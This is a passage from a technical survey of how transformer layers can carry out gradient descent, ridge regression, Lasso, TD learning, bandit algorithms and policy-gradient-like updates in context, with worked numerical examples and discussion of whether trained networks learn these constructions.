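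Bai and colleagues approximate the curve with straight pieces. In place of the softmax, they apply a ReLU to the scores and divide by the number of tokens. Each token holds $x_i$, $y_i$, the current weights $w$, a constant 1 and a marker $t_i$, which is 1 for context pairs and 0 for the query. Head $m$ uses

$$q_j = \begin{pmatrix} a_m w \\ b_m \\ d_m \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_i = \begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ y_i \\ 1 \\ R(1 - t_i) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_i = -\frac{N+1}{N}\,\eta\, c_m x_i ,$$

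and writes the result to the weight slot. For a context pair the score is $a_m w^\top x_i + b_m y_i + d_m$. For the query token it is lower by $2R$, where $R$ is large enough to make it negative, so the ReLU removes the query and the layer needs no mask. Together the heads compute

$$\sum_m c_m\, \mathrm{ReLU}(a_m w^\top x_i + b_m y_i + d_m) \approx \ell'(w^\top x_i,\, y_i),$$

and the residual connection adds the resulting step to $w$.

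Two heads with opposite scores handle the squared error exactly, as in the ReLU construction for Newton's method. In the running example with pairs (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3, both errors are negative at $w = 0$, so only one head has a nonzero output. After a step with $\eta = 1$, both errors are positive and only the other head's output is nonzero. The resulting weights are the same as in the stacked linear layers.

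Storing $w$ in every token makes the tokens about twice as wide, but it avoids the problem that causal masks cause for stacked layers. The labels never change, and each position applies its own weights to all the pairs it can attend to. With a small change to the normalisation, every position therefore runs ordinary gradient descent on the pairs before it. If inputs and labels arrive as alternating tokens, two masked layers with three heads each can first combine them into pairs.

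### How the errors add up

Suppose the sum of ReLUs is always within $\epsilon$ of the true derivative, and no input has norm greater than $B_x$. One layer's update then differs from the true gradient step by at most $\eta\epsilon B_x$. Each later layer starts from slightly wrong weights. If the loss is convex and $\eta \le 2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a gradient step never moves two points further apart, so it doesn't enlarge the existing error. The errors from the layers therefore at most add, and after $T$ steps the weights are off by at most $T\eta\epsilon B_x$. One more layer multiplies the weights by the query, so $T$ steps take $T + 1$ layers.

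The bound holds only for prompts whose inputs, labels and best weights stay within limits set in advance. Outside these limits, the ReLUs may not approximate the derivative well.

### Ridge regression and logistic regression

For ridge regression, a third head subtracts $\eta\mu w$ to account for the penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$. All three heads are exact, so the only error comes from stopping the descent early. If the eigenvalues of $S$ lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the condition number $(\beta + \mu)/(\alpha + \mu)$. In the running example, keeping the prediction error to at most 0.01 takes 80 layers without a penalty and 32 with $\mu = 0.5$. The exact solvers of the previous section need wider tokens, but their depth doesn't grow this fast on badly conditioned data.

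A generalised linear model predicts $g(w^\top x)$ for some increasing function $g$, and its standard loss has the derivative $g(w^\top x_i) - y_i$. In logistic regression the labels are 0 or 1, and $g$ is the sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, which turns a score $s$ into a probability. Three ReLUs and a constant already give a rough version of it:

$$g(s) \approx 0.018 + 0.051\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s+4) + 0.140\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s+2) - 0.140\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2).$$

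Between −4 and 4, this is never off by more than about 0.04.

Bai and colleagues bound the number of heads by a multiple of $1/\epsilon^2$, which is 10,000 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ before constants. This bound comes from a general result about smooth functions and is very loose here. The error of a piecewise linear fit shrinks with the square of the spacing, so about ten heads can approximate the sigmoid to within 0.01 on the same range. Bai and colleagues' statistical guarantee for logistic regression is even looser. About $\log N$ layers bring the error within order $d/N$ of the best possible, but the bound on heads per layer is on the order of $d^3 N$, or 320,000 for 20 dimensions and 40 examples. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* proved that, for the exponential loss, a single softmax head per layer takes exact normalised steps.

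### Lasso and the thresholding step

The Lasso suits problems in which most inputs are irrelevant. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + \mu \sum_{k=1}^d |w_k| ,$$

and the penalty on absolute values sets many weights to exactly zero. Plain gradient descent has difficulty with this penalty because it has a kink at zero. Proximal gradient descent instead takes a gradient step on the squared error alone, then moves every weight towards zero by $\eta\mu$ and stops it there if it would cross. For a single weight $u$, the second operation is

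$$u \;\to\; \mathrm{ReLU}(u - \eta\mu) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u - \eta\mu).$$

The attention heads take the gradient step, and the MLP does the thresholding. Theorem 10 of Bai and colleagues gives the MLP a hidden width of $2d$, but their appendix uses $4d$. The larger number makes sense because the MLP's residual connection adds the old weight to the output, and cancelling it takes two more ReLUs per coordinate.

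For example, let the labels of (1, 0) and (1, 1) both be 2, so that only the first coordinate matters. With $\eta = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the gradient step from zero gives (2, 1), and thresholding gives (1.8, 0.8). The second weight shrinks with each layer and is exactly zero after the sixth. The weights converge to (1.8, 0). Ridge regression with the same $\mu$ gives (1.53, 0.34), so it would predict 0.34 for the query (0, 1), where the right answer is 0.

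In the table of bounds, $B_w$ is twice the largest allowed length of the solution, $L_g$ is the steepest slope of $g$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ bound the eigenvalues of the Hessian before any penalty is added.

| Method | Layers | Heads per layer | Meaning of $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | $\big\lceil 2\,\frac{\beta+\mu}{\alpha+\mu} \log\frac{B_x B_w}{2\epsilon} \big\rceil + 1$ | 3 | error of the prediction |
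| Generalised linear model | $\big\lceil 2\,\frac{\beta}{\alpha} \log\frac{L_g B_x B_w}{\epsilon} \big\rceil + 1$ | order $\big(\frac{L_g B_x^2/\alpha + 1}{\epsilon}\big)^2$ | error of the prediction |
| Lasso | $\big\lceil \beta B_w^2/\epsilon \big\rceil + 1$ | 2 | Lasso loss above its minimum |

The Lasso bound has no logarithm because it also covers prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, where some directions have no curvature. Under this bound, ten times the accuracy requires ten times as many layers. In the example, the bound for $\epsilon = 0.01$ is 1,698 layers, although five steps are enough. For Gaussian inputs and a true weight vector with only $s$ nonzero entries, Bai and colleagues prove a better bound on depth. The number of examples then needs to grow only like $s \log d$, so adding irrelevant input dimensions requires few extra examples.

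### Descent on neural networks

The internal model can also be a small neural network,

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k\, \phi(v_k^\top x),$$

with activation function $\phi$. The gradient for the weights $v_k$ of one hidden unit is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell'(f(x_i),\, y_i)\; u_k\, \phi'(v_k^\top x_i)\; x_i .$$

In a linear model, the prediction is a single inner product and can be part of the attention score. Here the prediction is a sum over all the hidden units, and the transformer must finish this sum before it can compute the error. It must then backpropagate the error through $u_k$ and $\phi'$. Each gradient descent step therefore takes two transformer layers instead of one in the construction of Bai and colleagues. Giannou and colleagues had already run such training as a program on their looped transformer, but without comparable bounds on the transformer's size.

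The guarantee is also weaker because the loss of a neural network isn't convex. Where the loss curves downwards, a gradient step pushes nearby points apart. With a curvature of −1 and $\eta = 0.1$, every step makes an existing error 10% larger. After 50 steps, the accumulated error can be over 1,100 times the error from a single step, compared with 50 times in the convex case.

Wang, Jiang and Li (2024), in *In-context Learning on Function Classes Unveiled for Transformers*, extended the construction to networks with more than two layers. Wu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models*, calculated that $T$ gradient steps on an $n$-layer ReLU network take $(2n+4)T$ transformer layers, so a hundred steps on a six-layer network would need 1,600 layers. In their experiments on synthetic data, in-context learning matched direct training for networks with three,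 four and six layers.

To keep the model small, *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (2023) changes the architecture and approximates parts of the computation. The resulting model has fewer than two billion parameters and can fine-tune an internal transformer of 125 million parameters within one forward pass.

### Choosing by validation error

The right penalty for ridge regression depends on the noise. Suppose the true weights are Gaussian with variance $1/d$ per entry, the inputs are standard Gaussian and the labels have noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then ridge regression with penalty $\mu = d\sigma^2/N$ gives the Bayes-optimal prediction. With 20 dimensions and 20 examples, $\mu$ is 0.01 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.25 for $\sigma = 0.5$. If the noise level changes from prompt to prompt, any fixed penalty is wrong for some of them.

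Bai and colleagues construct a transformer that chooses the ridge regression penalty by validation. The markers $t_i$ divide the context pairs into a training part and a validation part. Separate groups of heads run ridge regression on the training part in parallel, with $K$ different penalties. Three more layers measure each resulting predictor's error on the validation part and output the best predictor, or a mixture of predictors that are nearly as good.

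For example, suppose the training pair is 1 → 3 and the validation pair is 2 → 3. Ridge regression with $\mu = 0.01$ gives a weight of 2.97 and predicts 5.94 for the validation input. With $\mu = 1$, the weight is 1.5 and the prediction is 3, which matches the validation label, so the transformer selects the larger penalty.

Running the methods in parallel requires a token width and a number of heads proportional to $K$. For large enough $N$ and $d$, the expected error exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by at most order $(\log K/N)^{1/3}$. A simple trade-off would explain the cube root. Holding out a fraction $a$ of the examples adds error of order $a$, while choosing between methods using only $aN$ examples adds about $\sqrt{\log K/(aN)}$, and the two balance when $a$ is about $(\log K/N)^{1/3}$. With two noise levels, and ignoring constants, the bound falls to 0.01 only at about 700,000 examples.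 The exact Bayes predictor doesn't need to hold out any examples, because it averages the ridge predictions, weighted by the probability of each noise level given the context.

### Testing the prompt first

A cheaper way to choose is to look at the data before fitting anything. Bai and colleagues consider prompts that may contain either regression or classification tasks. Their test averages a function $\psi(y_i)$ over the labels. The function is 1 if the label is 0 or 1, and falls linearly to zero at a distance $\epsilon$ from either. Each of these two peaks is a sum of three ReLUs, for instance

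$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(y + \epsilon) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - \epsilon)\big]$$

for the peak at 0, so one attention layer with six heads computes the average exactly. If it is 1, the transformer uses logistic regression, and if it is clearly lower, least squares. Another test measures how strongly inputs and labels correlate, so that a transformer can make a prediction only when the signal is strong enough.

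### What trained transformers do with mixed tasks

Bai and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with ReLU attention on tasks with 20 input dimensions. When they trained a separate network for each of five tasks, four networks matched the best standard algorithm. On sparse regression, with three nonzero weights and ten examples, the network beat least squares but matched the Lasso only for some penalties.

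They then trained single networks on mixtures of tasks, including GPT-2 models with softmax attention and a causal mask. One GPT-2 model was trained on data with two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5. After 20 examples, its error was close to the Bayes-optimal error at both levels, and it did better overall than ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Networks trained on only one noise level did well at that level but worse at the other. Another model, trained on both regression and classification, nearly matched least squares on the regression tasks and logistic regression on the classification tasks.

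These results show that the networks adapt to the prompt, but they don't show how. A network that averaged several ridge predictions would produce similar errors without holding out any examples. The linear attention networks of Vladymyrov and colleagues, for instance, adapted to the noise by rescaling their steps. In *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, Zhang and Ma (2026) propose a stricter test, which keeps the form of the prompt fixed and varies whether the data favour shrinkage, sparsity or robustness. A network counts as switching methods only if the method it favours changes with the data, stays the same under irrelevant changes and responds to targeted changes in its activations.

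The constructions also lead to a guarantee about training. If a transformer has the lowest possible loss on $n$ training prompts, its excess error on new linear regression prompts is at most of order $\kappa d/\sqrt{n} + d\sigma^2/N$, up to logarithmic factors. The constructions show that good weights exist, and with enough training prompts, a low training loss carries over to new prompts. However, the theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss.

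### Describing the algorithm in the prompt

All these transformers have their algorithms built into their weights. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, put the algorithm into the prompt instead. They take a softmax attention head that carries out the desired algorithm and write the entries of its matrices $W_K$, $W_Q$ and $W_V$ into every token, next to the data. The first layer of a fixed two-layer network multiplies the data by these matrices to get the head's keys, queries and values, and the second layer applies ordinary softmax attention to them. Changing the matrix entries in the prompt changes the algorithm, for example from a gradient step with one learning rate to a step with another.

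The network's weights no longer depend on the algorithm, but the input becomes much larger. If tokens have 21 entries and the three matrices are 21 by 21, the matrices have 1,323 entries in total, and the construction writes them all into each token twice. The first layer also needs many heads, because it computes each product with the grid lookup from the earlier softmax construction by Hu and colleagues. For 22 tokens, products between −10 and 10 and an error of 0.01, their formula gives 12,600 heads. One network can emulate any algorithm from a finite list, but *DeepThink* (2026) notes that the class of functions and the accuracy must be chosen before the weights are set.

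The experiments test much less than the theorem covers. Hu and colleagues trained one attention layer on a mixture of linear regression, ridge regression and Lasso tasks, then froze its weights. The prompts already contained the regression coefficients, so the layer only had to apply them to the inputs, not fit them. On linear regression and the Lasso, its error was slightly lower than that of layers trained for a single method, but on ridge regression its error was 0.071, compared with 0.004 for the single-method layer.

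*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses prompt tokens to encode the weights of a virtual neural network, which a fixed transformer then runs step by step. The prompt needs at most as many tokens as the sum of the weight matrices' ranks, so low-rank matrices need only short prompts. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that a fixed transformer can also combine prompts for simple programs and run them as one larger program.

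Someone must already know the algorithm and encode it in numbers that the fixed weights can use, which ordinary in-context learning does not require. Hu and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand. They leave open how a system could learn to write such prompts and whether the method works on language.

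## Reinforcement learning updates in the forward pass

In regression, every context pair contains the correct output for its input. A reinforcement learning agent has no such labels and has to work out how good each state is from the rewards it receives as it takes actions and moves through states.

Suppose an agent moves through three states and then stops. It receives a reward of 4 on leaving the last state and nothing before that. The value of a state is the sum of all rewards from there on, with a reward $k$ steps later multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the values of the three states, in order, are 1, 2 and 4.

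Temporal-difference learning, or TD, estimates values from observed transitions. Each state has a feature vector $x$, and its estimated value is $w^\top x$. If the agent goes from a state with features $x_i$ to one with features $x_i'$ and receives the reward $r_i$, the TD error is the reward plus the discounted next value, minus the current value:

$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma\, w^\top x_i' - w^\top x_i .$$

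The basic version, TD(0), adds a multiple of $\delta_i x_i$ to the weights. Its batch form averages over $N$ transitions:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i\, x_i .$$

### Why TD is not gradient descent

The update looks like a least-squares step with $r_i + \gamma w^\top x_i'$ as the label. This label depends on $w$, so it changes with every update, but TD treats it as constant when computing the step. For this reason TD is called a semi-gradient method.

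No other choice of loss would turn it into gradient descent. The average update direction is $b - Bw$, where

$$b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N r_i x_i, \qquad B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N x_i\,(x_i - \gamma x_i')^\top .$$

If this direction were minus the gradient of a fixed loss, $B$ would be the Hessian of that loss and therefore symmetric. In the example, let each state's feature vector have a single 1 in its own place. Then

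$$B = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -½ & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -½ \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is not symmetric. A transformer that runs TD is therefore doing something other than optimisation in the strict sense.

### One TD update per layer

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, construct such a transformer from linear attention. Each context token holds a state's features, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. The query token holds only the features of the state to be evaluated:

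$$e_i = \begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ \gamma x_i' \\ r_i \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e_{N+1} = \begin{pmatrix} x \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights, whose two products they call $P$ and $Q$, are

$$P W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K^\top W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} -A_\ell & A_\ell & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the layer divides its attention sum by $N$. The value is whatever the last slot contains, and the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $-x_i^\top A_\ell\,(x_j - \gamma x_j')$. If $s_j$ is the last slot of token $j$, one layer computes

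$$s_j \leftarrow s_j - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\; x_i^\top A_\ell\,(x_j - \gamma x_j') .$$

At $w = 0$ the TD errors equal the rewards, so the last slots already contain them. By the same induction as for stacked regression layers, each layer replaces the old errors with those of the updated weights

$$w_{\ell+1} = w_\ell + \frac{1}{N}\, A_\ell^\top \sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i\, x_i .$$

The query has no next features and no reward, so its slot contains $-w_\ell^\top x$, and negating it gives the value estimate. Theorem 1 proves this for any matrices $A_\ell$, which act as preconditioners. When $\gamma = 0$, the layer is the same as the one for preconditioned regression, with rewards as labels.

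In the example there are three transitions. With $A_\ell = 3I$, each layer changes a state's value by its full TD error:

| Layers | Estimated values | TD errors | Estimate for the first state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 2, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

In the first layer, the middle token has a score of 1.5 with the last token, whose slot contains 4. The middle token's slot therefore rises by $4 \cdot 1.5/3 = 2$, the new TD error of the middle state. The last token has a score of −3 with itself, so its slot falls from 4 to 0. The reward moves back one state per layer, so a two-layer network would still give the first state a value of zero.

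### Other ways to estimate values

Small changes to the weights or the mask give other algorithms. The residual gradient method does descend a fixed loss, the mean squared TD error, and adds $\delta_i (x_i - \gamma x_i')$ instead of $\delta_i x_i$. This loss is the ordinary least-squares loss with $x_i - \gamma x_i'$ as the input and $r_i$ as the label. To implement the method, Wang and colleagues add a second row of blocks, $(A_\ell, -A_\ell, 0)$, to the key-query product.

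In the example, its first step also gives the values 0, 0 and 4. The second step raises the middle value to 2. TD would leave the last value at 4, but this method lowers it to 3 because that also reduces the middle state's error.

TD($\lambda$) spreads information faster by giving earlier states a share of each TD error. It replaces $x_i$ in the update with an eligibility trace, which is a weighted sum of the features so far. Each feature's weight is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ for every step back. The only change the transformer needs is a mask that adds later tokens' errors to each token's value. With $\lambda = 1$, the trace for the last transition has the entries ¼, ½ and 1, so one layer computes all three values. The published mask contains powers of $\lambda$ without the discount, which would give 4, 4 and 4 after one layer, so it needs powers of $\gamma\lambda$ instead.

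In some problems, the agent compares each reward with the average reward so far instead of using a discount factor. The construction handles these problems with two heads and an extra memory slot. One head's mask subtracts the running average from the rewards, the other head reads the memory slot, and the layer adds both results to that slot.

### Training a network to predict values

To see what training produces, Wang and colleagues trained a linear attention network to predict state values in random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test environment for reinforcement learning. The training algorithm was itself TD, but it did not require the network to run TD within a prompt.

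The network applied one layer three times, each state had four features, and training could change every entry of the matrices. After training on 4,000 tasks, the matrices averaged over 30 runs closely matched the construction with $A = I$, up to scale. Networks of two and four layers also learned TD, although the same architecture can represent the residual gradient method. A single layer learned weights that leave out the next state's features, which is enough for the first step because all value estimates are still zero. When the features or the transition probabilities stayed the same across tasks, the network did not learn in-context TD.

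The proof about training covers much less. For a single layer trained with averaged updates, it identifies a set of weights that training can't leave once it enters. Some weights in this set make the layer perform a temporal-difference step, but others don't. The proof doesn't show that training enters the set, and it assumes that the features are random, symmetric around zero and independent of the transitions.

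Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) studied the multi-layer case in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their prompt lists every state once, with the average features of its successors, so it contains the full transition probabilities. Each layer computes the exact expected reward plus the discounted next value for every state, which multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 layers are enough to reduce the error to 1% of its initial value.

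They also prove that the TD weights minimise a training loss as depth goes to infinity. The loss is the size of the average update to $\theta$, so a value of zero means only that training would leave the weights unchanged. Setting all weights to zero in an unrestricted network also makes this loss zero, though the network then predicts zero for every state. The theorem excludes this case by fixing one entry of $PW_V$ at 1.

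In experiments, a 30-loop network learned the TD weights both when trained with TD and when trained with Monte Carlo targets, which are the discounted sums of rewards actually observed after a state. Because Monte Carlo training also produced these weights, the network did not simply copy the algorithm that trained it.

### Softmax layers and written-out updates

With softmax attention, a layer can update each state's value by a weighted average of TD errors from similar states. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, call this weighted softmax TD. Their tokens store a current value and a discounted next value instead of relying on a shared $w$. After each update, the network has to move each new value to the preceding token, where it serves as the next value. This step uses a fixed shift matrix, which is not part of a standard attention layer.

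The convergence proof requires each state to give more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of its attention to itself, or 95% for $\gamma = 0.9$. Three equally frequent states with features like those in the example would each give themselves only 58%. Even $\gamma = ½$ requires more than 75%, which they would reach only if the scores were multiplied by about 2. When the condition holds, the method behaves almost like a table with a separate entry for each state, and the error shrinks geometrically with depth, down to a floor of order $1/\sqrt{N}$.

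The same paper gives a result on the training loss, but it requires the context to grow much faster than the depth. One term in its bound is of order $L(2+\gamma)^{2L}/N$ for $L$ layers and $N$ transitions in the context. With ten layers and $\gamma = 0.9$, this term falls below 1 only after about 18 billion transitions, ignoring constants. In the experiments, three-layer networks still learned the right signs for the TD error and an almost diagonal key-query matrix.

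A single linear layer can also write each new weight vector into the prompt, as in the chain-of-thought construction for regression. In Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, the written token is $(0, 0, 1, w)$. This token's attention score with a context token is now the TD error, so each new token holds the weights after one more batch TD update.

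The analysis needs only a single observed trajectory, not the transition probabilities. The squared error falls geometrically with the number of written steps until it levels off at order $d/N$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. More steps can't reduce the error further because they reuse the same data. Networks trained with 16 written steps and all entries free to change developed the construction's block pattern.

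### From values to actions

Estimating values is only half of reinforcement learning, because the agent also has to choose actions. In a linear bandit, each action has a feature vector $x$ and an expected reward $w^\top x$ with unknown $w$. The LinUCB algorithm estimates $w$ by ridge regression on the rewards so far and picks the action with the largest

$$\hat w^\top x + c\,\sqrt{x^\top (H + \mu I)^{-1} x}, \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^\top .$$

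The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and it is larger in directions that the agent has rarely tried. Suppose the action (1, 0) has given a reward of 2 and (1, 1) a reward of 3. Ridge regression with $\mu = 1$ gives the weights (1.4, 0.8), as in the earlier example. The action (1, 0) then has a predicted reward of 1.4 and a bonus of $0.63c$, while (0, 1) has a predicted reward of 0.8 and a bonus of $0.77c$. LinUCB chooses (1, 0) for $c = 1$ and the less certain (0, 1) for $c = 5$.

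In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) construct transformers that approximate LinUCB, Thompson sampling and UCB value iteration. Thompson sampling draws a random $w$ from its distribution given the data so far, then takes the action that would be best if that $w$ were correct. UCB value iteration, which handles problems with several states, estimates the transition probabilities, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and plans backwards from the end of an episode.

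The depth that one decision requires can be estimated from the solvers in earlier sections. After 99 rounds with feature vectors of length at most 1 and $\mu = 1$, the eigenvalues of $H + \mu I$ lie between 1 and 100. For this range, gradient descent needed up to 231 looped passes or 27 separate layers to reduce the error to 1%, and Newton's method needs 15 iterations. As the number of rounds $N$ increases, these numbers grow like $N$, $\sqrt N$ and $\log N$, respectively. Other heads can compute the bonuses at the same time. Thompson sampling also needs a matrix square root, which takes a further iteration of matrix products.

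For value iteration, the number of layers needed depends on the length of the episode. Each planning step averages over next states, which attention can do, and takes a maximum over actions, which ReLUs can do because $\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$. The steps must run in sequence, so at one step per layer, an episode of 20 moves needs at least 20 layers.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang call Lin and colleagues' constructions overly complicated and point out that no one has shown that a network can learn them. Lin and colleagues do analyse training, but only training in which the network imitates an existing algorithm.

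Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a transformer to predict the best action given a state and a set of past interactions. It learned to explore when it could gather new data and to be cautious when it couldn't, though it wasn't explicitly trained to do either. In bandit problems, it explores because it learns how likely each action is to be the best one and samples actions with those probabilities, which is Thompson sampling.

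### Improving a policy with one layer

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) constructs a linear attention layer for SARSA, a version of TD that estimates the value of taking a given action in a given state. The tokens hold the features of state-action pairs, and the last token holds the current weights. The layer returns updated weights, much as in the chain-of-thought construction.

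The network performs only this update. A separate program chooses actions with high estimated values, with some random exploration, then collects the next transitions and assembles a new prompt.

They also cover actor-critic methods, which keep separate weights for the policy (the actor) and the value estimates (the critic). Both updates use the same TD errors, but the actor's update multiplies them by the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action. The layer can't compute this gradient, so the prompt has to supply it. When Liang and Lai replaced it with raw policy features, the network no longer recovered the exact update.

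Liang and Lai trained the network to imitate the correct SARSA or actor-critic update. They prove that gradient flow converges exponentially fast to the constructed weights if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. In their experiments, the blocks that matter started at small random values and the rest started at zero. After 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions, the learned blocks had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the construction.

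On 100 new tasks, repeated updates by the network improved the policy almost exactly as the original algorithms did. Both stayed somewhat below the best possible return, which Liang and Lai attribute to the linear value estimates. That explanation seems unlikely for SARSA, because 36 random features can almost always represent any table of values for the 36 state-action pairs. Exploration or unfinished learning is a more plausible cause. With nonlinear attention, two ReLU heads matched the SARSA teacher, but a single softmax head did not.

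### Scored outputs as data

Language models can also improve an answer when the prompt shows earlier attempts with their scores. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, compare this to REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an output more likely in proportion to its score. Each token holds the embedding $y_i$ of an output and its score $r_i$. In their linear attention layer, the key contains only the score, the query vector contains a 1, and the value is the embedding. The hidden state $h$, from which the model produces its next output, changes to

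$$h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N r_i\, y_i .$$

For comparison, suppose the model gives an output $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(h^\top W_{\text{out}}\, y)$. The gradient of the log-probability of $y_i$ with respect to $h$ is $W_{\text{out}}(y_i - \bar y)$, where $\bar y$ is the average embedding under the model's current probabilities. REINFORCE multiplies each gradient by that output's score and averages over the outputs. If the scores average to zero, the terms with $\bar y$ cancel. If $W_{\text{out}}$ is also the identity, the two updates are equal.

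Centring the scores changes the direction of the update. Take two outputs with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) and scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Raw scores move $h$ along (0.8, 0.6), towards both outputs, while centred scores move it along (0.1, −0.1), away from the worse one. A softmax over the scores gives only positive weights, so it can never move $h$ away from a bad output. A slightly larger construction would need neither condition, because an earlier attention layer could compute the mean score and the value matrix could include $W_{\text{out}}$.

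Kaneko and Baldwin also bound how far one such update can shift the model's output probabilities. The bound follows from the limited size of the step, and they note that it doesn't mean the model optimises a penalised reward.

They then tested five pretrained models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using eight scored outputs per prompt. On reading comprehension and mathematics tasks, the rank correlation between an output's score and the change in its log-probability was between 0.49 and 0.74. It was close to zero when they shuffled the scores. Because the prompts listed outputs from lowest to highest score, shuffling also removed the link between score and position. But when the prompts contained no scores, the correlation on the reading task was only 0.06. If the outputs were still in the same order, this suggests that position had little effect.

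In some attention heads, the key-query products tracked the scores. Halving the output of these heads weakened the correlation by 31 to 42%, while halving the output of random heads changed it by less than 5%. This is good evidence that the models use the scores.

The evidence for a policy gradient is weaker. Across models and tasks, the probability changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with those from one step of REINFORCE fine-tuning. Any method that favours high-scoring outputs would show some similarity, and the prompts asked for a higher-scoring output. A model that only followed this instruction could produce the same pattern.

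## What an existence proof says about trained networks

An attention layer with the right weights can take a gradient step. It is tempting to conclude that language models learn from their prompts in this way, but that conclusion needs three further claims, each with its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | What can support it |
|---|---|
| Some weights run the algorithm | A calculation with explicit weights |
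| These weights minimise a training loss | A proof about that loss, for a given architecture and distribution of prompts |
| Training reaches them | A proof about the course of training, or an inspection of trained weights |
| A pretrained language model uses them | Measurements and interventions on that model |

None of these claims follows from the one above it. A layer can take gradient steps with $\eta = 100$, but its predictions would be very inaccurate. Training can stall before it reaches the weights with the lowest loss. And a network trained only on regression prompts differs from a language model in both its data and its objective.

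### Weights with the lowest training loss

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, study a single layer of linear attention trained on data with standard Gaussian inputs and true weight vectors, and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They prove that at every global minimum of the training loss, the layer makes the same prediction as one gradient step from zero. Like the theorem by Ahn and colleagues for noise-free labels, this goes beyond the construction because it rules out a different algorithm that does equally well.

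To see why the theorem holds, note that for each prompt the layer applies some weight vector $w_{\text{eff}}$ to the query. The best vector for the prompt is the ridge regression solution $w_{\text{ridge}}$, with a penalty that matches the noise. Up to a constant, the training loss is the average squared distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = C + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_{\text{eff}} - w_{\text{ridge}} \rVert^2 .$$

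The layer can't produce $w_{\text{ridge}}$, which requires a matrix inverse. We can use two symmetries to find the closest vector it can produce. Let $g = \sum_i y_i x_i$.

First, reversing the sign of every label leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged but reverses both $w_{\text{ridge}}$ and $g$. Any part of $w_{\text{eff}}$ that stays the same under this reversal is therefore uncorrelated with them. The remaining parts are all of the form "a fixed matrix times $g$". Second, rotating all the inputs also leaves the distribution unchanged, which forces the averages of $w_{\text{ridge}}\, g^\top$ and $g g^\top$ to be multiples of the identity. A single number $\eta/N$ then makes $w_{\text{ridge}} - \frac{\eta}{N} g$ uncorrelated with everything the layer can produce. The loss becomes

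$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = C' + \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert w_{\text{eff}} - \frac{\eta}{N}\, g \Big\rVert^2 ,$$

and the minimum is at $w_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{N} g$, the weights after one gradient step.

The learning rate is $\eta = N/(N + d + 1 + \sigma^2)$, so noise makes the step smaller. With $N = 20$ pairs and $d = 5$ dimensions, raising the noise variance $\sigma^2$ from 0 to 5, the variance of the noise-free labels, lowers the learning rate from 0.77 to 0.65.

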